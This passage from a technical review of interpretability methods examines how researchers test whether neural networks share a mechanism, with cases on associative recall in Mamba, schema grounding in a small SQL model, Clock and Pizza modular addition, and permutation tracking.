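where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mamba's usual state size is 16. If we assume it here, along with 256 dimensions, 32 pairs and 8,192 tokens, we get Φ(9.24 − 4.25), or practically 1. Koren and colleagues derived the formula for the simplified model and checked it against the best of several training runs, so it estimates what a model has room for and not what training will usually achieve. It suggests that the two-layer Mamba's 90.3% was due to imperfect training more than to a lack of room. The one-layer model's higher score points the same way.

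### Direct retrieval or induction?

The earlier version of the paper concluded that Mamba used direct retrieval. The revision concludes that Mamba does induction through the convolution and uses the state only for retrieval. The original measurements did not change. Both versions report that no joined pair passes from Mamba's first layer to its second. But a joined pair does pass from the convolution to the state within a layer, which the original test could not detect.

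Comparing Mamba with Based makes the problem with the original site clearer. Based has a short convolution followed by linear attention, and Koren and colleagues describe their simplified Mamba layer as linear attention preceded by a convolution. The operations and their order are nearly the same, but only Based has a layer boundary between them. A test at layer boundaries can therefore label one model as using induction and the other as using direct retrieval when the models differ mostly in how their operations are divided into layers.

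The revision also relaxed the definition of the intended mechanism. Arora and colleagues first held that a model should store the association at the value. Most of their Mamba models don't, so they count as using induction only if storing it at another intermediate position is also allowed. This seems reasonable, because a solution can be sound without storing the association at the value.

However, the change came after the results, so it should be tested with a new experiment. One option is to train Mamba with a kernel size of 2 and check whether restoring the convolution's output at the value now brings back the answer, as the account predicts.

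A model that uses induction may still struggle with long lists. Even after joining the pairs, Mamba has to store them in a fixed-size state, and Based has to fit them into the fixed-size array of its linear attention. Of the four models that did well, only Attention avoids this limit. To predict how a model will handle long lists, we therefore need to know what kind of memory it retrieves from, as well as whether it uses induction.

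### Does Mamba need the convolution?

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) got a result that conflicts with the kernel-size experiment. They trained one-layer models on a version of recall with several queries per list, and removed or added components.

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a short convolution | 99% |
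| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

The Attention results fit the revised account well. Attention compares the query with a matching vector at each position. If a convolution mixes the preceding token into these vectors, the vector at the 3 contains C, and a single layer can find it and copy the 3. Adding the convolution only to the matching vectors gave 99% accuracy, while adding it only on the query side left accuracy at 2%.

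The last row is hard to reconcile with Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba couldn't learn recall without a convolution. Koren and colleagues' results seem to support that finding, but they show only that a stripped-down model needs a convolution and leave open whether a full Mamba does. In their experiment with 16 pairs, accuracy was 1.00 with a kernel size of 2 and fell to 0.06 with a kernel size of 1, about what a model would get by guessing among the 16 values. They removed components cumulatively, so by that stage the model had also lost its gate, its activation function and the mechanism by which its state decays.

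Differences in training may explain the rest of the conflict. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 16 for Arora and colleagues, and searched more finely for a good learning rate. They found that Mamba scored close to zero outside a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can easily miss, whereas two-layer Attention worked over a wide range. It seems safest to conclude that Mamba relies on the convolution when it has one and learns recall much more easily with it, but may be able to recall values without it.

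The same sensitivity complicates comparisons between architectures. DeltaNet's likelihood was 85.3% with 64 dimensions, 55.5% with 128 and 84.8% with 256. Larger models have more capacity, so the drop at 128 is probably an accident of training, even though Okpekpe and Orvieto found DeltaNet much more stable than Mamba. An evaluator who tested only the 128-dimension model would have ranked DeltaNet well below Mamba.

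Training curves can't replace interventions here. In Transformers, the loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce, often changes suddenly when induction heads form. But Okpekpe and Orvieto saw such a change both in one-layer Attention, which never learned the task, and in one-layer Mamba, which did.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, every value comes directly after its key, which suits a short convolution well. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value can be farther apart.

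A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the texts. It starts with a placeholder and repeatedly replaces placeholders according to rules, each of which has a probability, until only ordinary tokens are left. Here is a tiny invented grammar, with placeholders in capitals:

S → P m Q t

P → b k

Q → c f g

Starting from S, these rules produce

b k m c f g t

The last token in each rule is the parent of the other tokens that the rule introduces. So k is the parent of b, g is the parent of c and f, and t is the parent of m. The model is given one of these tokens as a query and has to return its parent. The parent of b comes right after it, but the parent of m comes four positions after m, too far for a single convolution with a kernel size of 4.

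Parents are roughly like head words in natural language. In "the old dog", the noun "dog" determines what kind of phrase it is, and "the" and "old" depend on "dog". In the researchers' grammars, each placeholder has its own distribution of likely parents. The grammars have 40 placeholders, nested up to ten levels deep, and either 20 or 8,192 ordinary tokens.

The researchers also tried asking for a token's rightmost sibling instead of its parent. Nearly every model scored above 80%, so those queries didn't help compare architectures, and the researchers went back to asking for the parent.

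The mechanisms were largely the same as in ordinary recall. Attention and Based used induction, storing information about the child at the parent's position, so induction doesn't require the parent and child to be adjacent. Mamba again retrieved in a single layer. The direct-retrieval models tended to retrieve in the second layer with 8,192 tokens and used a mixture of layers with 20 tokens.

This time, removing Mamba's convolutions did not stop it from learning Treecall. Interventions showed that it had switched to two-layer induction like Attention's. Its first layer moved information about the child to the parent's position, and its second layer retrieved the answer. So Mamba's state can do the joining without a convolution. That makes the 98% reported by Okpekpe and Orvieto less surprising, although their models had only one layer and must have solved the task differently.

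Accuracy is harder to interpret on Treecall than on ordinary recall, because a model can learn which parents are common in the grammar and guess those. One-layer Attention failed at ordinary recall but scored 74.69% on Treecall with 20 tokens, compared with 96.25% for two layers.

### Held-out pairs

To separate recall from knowledge of the grammar, Arora and colleagues trained models on only 80% of the possible pairs of query and answer in the earlier version of the paper, using the easiest Treecall setting, with 20 tokens. The other 20% appeared only in the final test. For instance, a model might have seen c as a query and g as an answer during training, but never g as the answer to c.

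All the architectures did much worse on the new combinations. Attention with 256 dimensions scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on held-out ones. Mamba generalised meaningfully, but less well than Attention. H3 did poorly on familiar pairs but, surprisingly, beat Mamba on held-out ones at three of the five model sizes. BaseConv hardly generalised at all.

Interventions gave much the same results on familiar and held-out pairs in every model except BaseConv, so the other models weren't switching to another mechanism for new combinations. BaseConv used induction much less on held-out pairs than on familiar ones.

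Arora and colleagues concluded that induction was no more general than direct retrieval. Their results support this, since BaseConv had learned a form of induction that barely generalised to new pairs, while H3 generalised well without induction. Nobody could have predicted how well a model would do on new pairs just from knowing whether it used induction or direct retrieval.

The researchers contrasted Attention with Mamba as two entirely different solutions, but if Mamba also joins pairs inside its layer, as the later finding suggests, the two may generalise for similar reasons. The intervention on the convolution used ordinary recall, where the pairs are adjacent, so it doesn't show how Mamba joins the more distant pairs in Treecall. The test also varied which tokens went together but not how many pairs a model had to remember, so induction with ordinary attention could still have its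 expected advantage on long lists.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small models on synthetic tasks. Their largest models had 256 dimensions and at most three layers, and were trained only on the task. Larger models trained on ordinary text may fail at recall for additional reasons. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found that recall in Mamba-2 models with seven to eight billion weights was limited by both the size of the state and the gates that control what enters it.

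## A second example: a database-query model trained with and without the schema

Arora and colleagues didn't know beforehand how each architecture they compared would recall a value. Habibi and colleagues, however, trained two copies of one model on different inputs, so that only one copy could learn the intended mechanism. We can therefore use their results to judge the test itself, which should pass that copy and fail the other.

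### Translating English into SQL

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A database stores its data in tables with named columns, and its schema lists those names. People asking for data in English often use other words. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema might be

CREATE TABLE backup (website TEXT)

and the right query is then

SELECT website FROM backup

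The intended mechanism, schema grounding, is to find the name in the schema that matches the word in the request. The shortcut is to learn during training that "url" usually becomes "website" and ignore the schema.

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) generated the data in *TinySQL*. In their first version, requests used the exact names from the schema. A model trained on it took table names from the schema but copied column names from the request. To prevent the copying, they made a second version with synonyms in the requests.

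Habibi and colleagues used the synonym version to train two copies of TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights previously trained only on short stories. They trained both copies on the same requests and target queries, but included the schemas for one (the schema-trained model) and left them out for the other (the request-only model).

Harrasse and colleagues write that the synonyms make it impossible to produce correct SQL from the request alone, but they replaced only 80% of table names and 50% of column names, and drew all names from pools of 200 tables and 300 columns. With 76,500 training examples in their standard split, a model could memorize most of the translations from synonym to name.

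### Accuracy in four conditions

Exact match is the share of queries identical to the reference query, and field accuracy is the share of table and column names that are correct.

| Model | Schema in test prompt | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-only | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Request-only | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Schema-trained | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Schema-trained | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

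Even without a causal test, the models differ by 22 points on exact match. Habibi and colleagues instead emphasise field accuracy, where the gap is less than six points when each model gets the kind of prompt it was trained on. They argue that such a small gap hides a large difference in mechanism.

The two measures differ because one wrong name makes the whole query wrong. Tables in TinySQL have two to 12 columns, and a query asks for from one to all of them. If each number in these ranges is equally likely, an average query contains about five names, including the table's. The chance of getting five names right is roughly 0.935⁵ = 0.71 for the request-only model and 0.991⁵ = 0.96 for the schema-trained one. These values are close to the exact-match scores.

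### Three rules for schema grounding

For the mechanistic test, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts. The original prompt in each pair had the correct column name in its schema, and the corrupted prompt had another word in that place. There were 20 pairs of each type:

| Type | Example | Relation between the words |
|---|---|---|
| DB synonyms | price, cost | Related, both column names in training |
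| Non-DB synonyms | mouse, rat | Related, neither a column name |
| DB scramble | price, brand | Unrelated, both column names in training |
| Non-DB scramble | mouse, car | Unrelated, neither a column name |
| Super-scramble | price, rat | A column name and a word that never was one |

They measured the model's preference for the original word by subtracting the replacement word's logit from the original word's. The gap for a pair is

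Δ = preference in original prompt − preference in corrupted prompt

The first rule, sensitivity, requires |Δ| ≥ 0.4.

For the second rule, recovery, they ran the corrupted prompt again and restored the original activation at the schema token, one layer at a time. The best layer had to recover at least 90% of the gap:

min(largest gain at any layer, |Δ|) / |Δ| ≥ 0.9

where a gain is a change in the direction of Δ.

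The third rule, consistency, requires the layer that reaches 90% for the most pairs to reach 90% for the pair being tested as well. A pair passes overall only if it satisfies all three rules.

As an invented example, suppose the preference is 2.0 in the original prompt and 0.5 in the corrupted one, so Δ is 1.5. If restoring layer 1 raises the preference to 1.9, the gain is 1.4 and the recovery is 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93. The pair passes if layer 1 is also the most common high-recovery layer.

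The first rule is a behavioural test, since it changes the input and compares the model's output scores. Only the other two rules can provide evidence about the model's internals.

### Pass rates and conflicting effect sizes

The schema-trained model passed on 76 pairs and the request-only model on 59. The effect in the table below is the schema-trained model's average gap minus the request-only model's. Habibi and colleagues report different values for this effect in their text and their results table.

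| Type | Schema-trained passes | Request-only passes | Effect in their table | Effect in their text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB synonyms | 55% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.57 for synonyms |
| Non-DB synonyms | 80% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.57 for synonyms |
| DB scramble | 75% | 70% | 0.51 | Not given |
| Non-DB scramble | 95% | 85% | 2.28 | 1.61 |
| Super-scramble | 75% | 70% | 0.77 | 2.35 |
| Overall | 76% | 59% | 0.93 | 1.23 |

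The overall figure in the text follows from the average gaps reported there, 1.88 and 0.65. The table's overall figure is also consistent with its five effects, which average 0.93. The differing figures therefore seem to come from two versions of the experiment rather than a misprint. Both versions favour the schema-trained model, but we can't tell which corruption had the largest effect.

Thirteen of the 17 extra passes came from the synonym pairs, where the schema-trained model passed 27 out of 40 and the request-only model passed 14. On the scrambled pairs, they passed 49 and 45 out of 60. The synonym pairs are also more relevant to schema grounding because they have a right answer. If someone asks for a price and the schema lists "cost", a model that uses the schema should write "cost". In a scrambled pair, the schema might list only "brand", so no correct query exists.

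As further evidence for a reusable circuit, Habibi and colleagues report that layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the schema-trained model's passing pairs, while the request-only model's most common layer accounted for 34%. This compares three layers with one. Harrasse and colleagues describe their 33-million-weight model as having two layers, which conflicts with the 89% figure because layers 0 to 2 would then cover the whole model. If the model has four layers, an even spread of passing pairs would put 75% in the first three.

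### How a model trained without schemas can pass

A model that had never been given a schema passed 59% of the time, so passing alone isn't good evidence of schema grounding. A likely reason is contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher logit to any token already in the prompt, even a random one. Very improbable answers could become 10 to 100 times as probable when they appeared in the prompt as distracting words.

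Suppose that a word's presence in the prompt raises its logit by b, and that the model makes no other use of the schema. If d is the preference when neither word is present, the original prompt gives d + b and the corrupted one gives d − b, so

Δ = (d + b) − (d − b) = 2b

A boost of only 0.2 logits is then enough to pass the first rule, and a boost of 0.33 would explain the request-only model's whole average gap. By comparison, a tenfold increase in a small probability is a boost of about 2.3 logits. Niu and colleagues didn't test a model this small, so entrainment is only a hypothesis here. Entrainment may also explain some of the schema-trained model's passes.

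The first rule is lenient in two other ways. A preference that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 passes, even though the model would still choose "price" over "cost" when the schema lists only "cost". Because the definition uses the absolute difference, a model could also pass by preferring "price" more strongly when the schema no longer lists it. Elsewhere the paper gives the threshold as Δ > 0.4, which would exclude this second case, and it isn't clear which version produced the pass rates.

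### Recovery at the changed token

The two prompts in a pair differ only at the schema token, so restoring its activation before the first layer must succeed, as it would for the key in the recall task. StefanHex's tutorial on these methods describes patching at the earliest layers as "basically patching the input".

Habibi and colleagues say they replaced the activation at every layer from 0 upwards, but not whether they did this before or after the layer's computation. If they did it before, every pair that passed the first rule would pass the second at layer 0. It would also pass the third, because layer 0 would reach 90% for every pair. The results of 76% and 59% would then just be the shares of pairs with a gap of at least 0.4.

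If it was after, recovery is still likely at early layers but not guaranteed, because attention in layer 0 has already carried information about the corrupted word to later positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports that in a ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position at layer 0 had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one, and that the pattern had reversed by layers 3 to 4. Recovery in layers 0 to 2 is about what we'd expect from any model whose output depends on the changed word.

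At the changed token, it is useful to know the layer where recovery stops. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model in which restoring swapped names worked only until layers 13 to 16, where other positions read them. For the SQL model, we'd want to find the layer where the schema token stops mattering and the position that matters next.

A model without a schema-checking circuit can also pass the second rule if a patch merely damages it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such damage can improve the difference between two logits by lowering the wrong answer's logit. They recommend checking each answer's score separately.

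### How certain is the 17-point gap?

If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

17 ± 1.96 × √(76 × 24 / 100 + 59 × 41 / 100) = 17 ± 13

or about 4 to 30 percentage points. Since both models ran on the same 100 pairs, a paired comparison would be better, but it requires knowing how many pairs only one of them passed. If the schema-trained model passed every pair that the other did, the interval would be about 10 to 24 points. With the smallest overlap the totals allow, it would be about 2 to 32.

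All of these intervals exclude zero, so the models probably differ on prompts like these, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations of a single model with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

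For categories of 20 pairs, the usual formula can give an interval that extends above 100%. The schema-trained model passed 19 of 20, and the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 76% to 99%. None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs, because there was only one model of each kind.

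### Removing the schema from the prompt

Testing both models without the schema is much simpler and separates them better. The schema-trained model's field accuracy is then 40.4% and its exact match is zero, while the request-only model scores 93.5% and 72.1%. This is strong evidence that the first model depends on a schema and the second doesn't, and the test requires no access to activations.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses the same approach and reports that six models answered 40–69% of basic questions about images correctly, but only 5–9% when the image was withheld.

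Removing input also makes the prompt unlike anything in training, so the schema-trained model may fail partly because the empty space is unfamiliar. The reverse test suggests that unfamiliar prompts matter. Adding a schema to the request-only model's prompt reduced its exact match from 72.1% to 10.4%, even though that model doesn't need a schema.

Changing the schema is therefore a better test than deleting it. *LuthorSQL* (2026) used a language model to rename every table and column in eight databases so that old and new names shared no word of three or more letters. It rewrote the reference queries to match and confirmed that all 177 still returned the original results. A model that had memorised "website" would keep writing it after the renaming and get the query wrong. Accuracy on renamed schemas would test schema grounding more directly than field accuracy on familiar names.

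Neither kind of behavioural test shows how a model uses the schema. The schema-trained model might match each requested word to a column, or it might copy column names in order. A mechanistic test could distinguish these methods, but the three rules don't, because both depend on the schema token.

### A sharper test

One improvement would be to change the request and leave the schema alone. Suppose the schema is

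CREATE TABLE backup (website TEXT, image TEXT)

and the original prompt asks for "url", while the corrupted one asks for "photo". The right answer changes from "website" to "image". Both column names appear in both prompts, so entrainment can't explain a switch between them.

We then run the corrupted prompt and restore the original activations at the two column names, after the first layer or later. These tokens are the same in both prompts, so if restoring them brought back "website", it would mean that the model had moved information there, as with the value's position in the recall test. It can do this because the request comes before the schema. A model with a memorised dictionary might answer both requests correctly, but this intervention shouldn't restore its original answer. Success in the schema-trained model would therefore be good evidence that it relates the request to the columns.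 Failure would be less informative, because the model might make the comparison at the end of the prompt instead.

The evaluator should also report the pass rate for each rule separately and run the test on the original TinyStories model, which had no SQL training. If that model also passed on about half the pairs, the request-only model's 59% would be weak evidence of what it learned from the SQL data.

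Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds, including minimum gaps of 0.25 and 0.3 and recoveries of 80% and 95%, and the schema-trained model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead. They still think the thresholds need calibrating on control tasks with known mechanisms. They also warn that patching may recover an answer by an unintended route, and suggest checking the results with path patching or ablation. Such rules, they add, become hard to write for more complex tasks, and they present the work as a position paper.

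## Deciding whether two models share a mechanism

Whether two models share a mechanism depends on how much detail we include when we describe it. Based and Mamba seemed to work differently when Arora and colleagues looked only at what passed between layers, but similarly when they intervened inside a layer. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns a simpler task, modular addition. One group concluded that two networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms, and another group later examined the same networks and concluded that they used the same one.

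### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer Transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They compared an ordinary Transformer with one whose attention weights stayed constant, so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to represent the numbers as evenly spaced points on several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each circle.

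The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles of the two points. On a circle of 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network works with coordinates, not angles, so it has to multiply:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Attention can do this because it multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on activations.

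The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The coordinates of 10 are (0.50, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). Its angle is 15°, half of the 30° we want. For every pair that adds up to 1, the midpoint is on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives the position of 1. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding its slice of a pizza. This takes addition and absolute values, which an ordinary perceptron layer can compute.

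Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score:

Clock score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

Pizza score = distance of the midpoint from the centre × Clock score

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm less reliable for numbers that are far apart on the circle:

| Sum | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
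| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Several circles help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

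### Scores, gradients and one intervention

One of the two measures Zhong and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart is distance irrelevance. It is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It should be 0 in an ideal Pizza network, where the difference alone determines the score. It was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one. In an ideal Clock network, the score wouldn't vary, so the ratio would be undefined. The ordinary network's scores did vary, mostly with the sum a + b, which the researchers hadn't expected.

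Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's vector affects a score in the same way as the same change to the second's. In a Pizza network, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the effects should be identical. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The network with constant attention scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%.

Neither measure involves an intervention. Distance irrelevance uses only the network's output scores, so it is a behavioural measure. Gradient symmetricity estimates the effect of tiny changes without making them, much as attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap.

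The interventional evidence comes from circle isolation, in which the researchers replaced the number vectors with versions that kept only one circle. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as we'd expect from the Pizza algorithm. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles left, the two networks scored 91.4% and 100% respectively. This is good evidence of a specific weakness in the constant-attention network, but circle isolation is a kind of ablation. Nobody inserted a new midpoint or angle to check that the answer changed accordingly.

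With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas overlap, so the 75% isn't a sign that the network was partly a Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that the functions used to describe the other algorithm still explained 81% of the variance.

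Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in which attention was partly constant and partly learned. Mostly constant attention led to Pizza, and mostly learned attention led to Clock. The transition was fairly sharp and came later in wider networks. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Clock and Pizza describe only a minority of the solutions the researchers found, since both rely on arranging the numbers in circles. About 34% of the one-layer Transformers in these experiments did this, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

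### One algorithm at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split one modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can add them modulo 7 and modulo 13, since 91 is 7 × 13, which gives 3 and 10. The answer is 10, because it is the only non-negative number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

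A prime number such as 59 can't be split like this, but the circles provide an approximate substitute. Neurons that belong to one circle are active for a group of answers close together on that circle. The right answer scores high on every circle, but a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. By their formula, five randomly chosen circles are enough for 59 possible answers to give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the right one.

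The researchers tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain perceptrons. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b. When they replaced the neurons with the fitted waves, accuracy didn't fall in most settings. This intervention shows that, in those settings, whatever the fitted waves leave out isn't needed for the right answers. In Transformers with more than one layer, the neurons in later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b.

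This result is consistent with the original distinction. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. They say that Clock and Pizza circuits could be two ways of computing the same features. To explain why earlier studies disagreed, they refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out the procedure. On this view, the two networks differ in how their parts work but are the same at a more abstract level.

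### The same representation in the same networks

A later paper by much the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), does contradict it. The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the first layer after attention, where the algorithms should diverge. They grouped the neurons by circle and plotted each group's activity for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. A Clock network should produce a ring, because only the sum of the angles matters, while a Pizza network should produce a filled disc, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each.

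The researchers also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the pair of numbers that most activated each neuron. In both types, the two numbers were usually close together on the neuron's circle. The distance between the two types' distributions of these pairs was 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale where identical distributions score 0. The distance from either type to a perceptron that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side was 0.17 to 0.21. They conclude that the Clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice.

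The two types of network still differed by a small but statistically significant amount. Gradient symmetricity separated them fairly well on average, with a distance of 0.78 compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance, though neither measure classified every network correctly. Some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention also had a term that depends on a + b, as the Clock algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this attention as a weak non-linearity. A shared disc also doesn't explain why one of the released networks failed at particular differences when only one circle was left, while the other did not.

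Both networks seem to mainly add vectors, and learned attention seems to contribute some multiplication. The evidence for the disc is observational, and the remaining 1% of the variance could affect the answer. A direct test would be to remove the a + b term from the ordinary network, isolate one circle, and see if the network fails on nearly opposite pairs.

Researchers still use the older classification. Zhong and colleagues classified a network as Pizza if its distance irrelevance was below 0.6, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for its networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites both the finding of two algorithms and the claim to have unified them.

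### Two ways of tracking permutations

Language models can also learn different algorithms for the same task, and here the difference has practical consequences. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to follow a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, rather than applying the rearrangements one at a time. Each layer doubles the number of steps that an activation summarises, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

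The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same however we choose them. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA. That took two swaps, and the only orders we can reach with an even number are ABC, BCA and CAB. Parity therefore rules out half the possible answers, and a model can compute it in a few layers by counting the odd rearrangements. The model then works out which of the remaining orders is correct in roughly the associative way.

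To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues corrupted the first rearrangement in the series, then restored the original activations at one layer for every position from the start up to some point. Restoring all the positions has to work, so the informative result is the shortest stretch that brings back the original answer. For a series of eight rearrangements, the idealised algorithms predict these lengths, if we assume that the first layer finishes computing parity:

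| Layers completed | One at a time | Associative | Parity-associative, same parity | Parity-associative, different parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

"Same parity" means that the original and corrupted inputs lead to final orders of the same parity. The two associative algorithms predict the same lengths for such pairs, so an evaluator who used only these pairs couldn't distinguish the algorithms. When the parity differs, the last position already contains the wrong parity after one layer, and correcting it requires restoring every position up to and including the last. Restoring fewer positions can recover the rest of the information but leaves the parity wrong, and the researchers confirmed that the models then made this kind of error.

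Some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time. Training runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could end with different algorithms. Probes gave the same classification as the interventions. They could read the parity from early layers in parity-associative models, but not until the last layer, if at all, in associative models. The researchers stress that these signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

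Both types of model were reliable on series up to about the length they had seen in training. Beyond that, the associative models generally did better. At some longer lengths, the parity-associative models still got the parity right but not the order. The researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on parity alone. This led to the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one.

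### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In all these comparisons, someone had to think of the candidate algorithms first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a measure called congruity that avoids this. They reason that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every implementation, so they sample some by altering parts of a model that don't matter for the task:

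1. Make two variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its answers.
2. Measure the distance between sets of activations by how badly a linear map from one set predicts the other.
3. Check whether the two variants of the first model are closer to each other than one of them is to a variant of the second model. Then do the same starting from the second model.
4. Repeat this n times, and let s be the total number of checks, out of 2n, in which the variants of the same model were closer.

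congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an algorithm, a variant should be as close to the other model as to its sibling, so about half the checks succeed, s/n is about 1, and congruity is about 1. If siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. With 100 repetitions, 95 successes from one side and 85 from the other would give an s/n of 1.8 and a congruity of 1 − |1.8 − 1| = 0.2.

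Congruity can be a perfect 1 even when the first set of checks separated the models every time. This happens when the first model's variants are always closer to each other and the second model's never are, because s/n is again 1. Such a result could arise if one model's variants hardly differ and the other's differ a lot. An evaluator should therefore report the two success rates separately.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates. They compiled each algorithm into a Transformer and used the training method from InterpBench to produce 100 implementations of it, with two to six layers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

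Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm and low between implementations of different algorithms. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each algorithm with itself, the average between different sorting algorithms must be lower. Even so, the measure seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

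Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the name task, indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium solve it in the same way, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different solution. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia-160M was more similar than expected to GPT-2 medium, as was Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and both exceptions are unexplained.

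These results agree with the earlier circuit studies, but they don't show that congruity detected the mechanism. Models in the same family also share their training data and most of their design, which could by itself make their activations similar. A better test would use models from one family that have learned different algorithms. The permutation-tracking models of Li and colleagues would be ideal, since some of them started from the same weights and differed only in the order of their training data.

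### What congruity assumes

The mathematical guarantees behind congruity depend on four assumptions. The two models must give similar outputs on the task. A small change in a model's circuit must cause only a proportionately small change in its activations. The distance between two implementations must depend on a fixed set of observable components, and those components must be recoverable from the activations with little error. The guarantees also weaken when an algorithm has very different implementations, because the distance between two models is then weak evidence of whether they share it.

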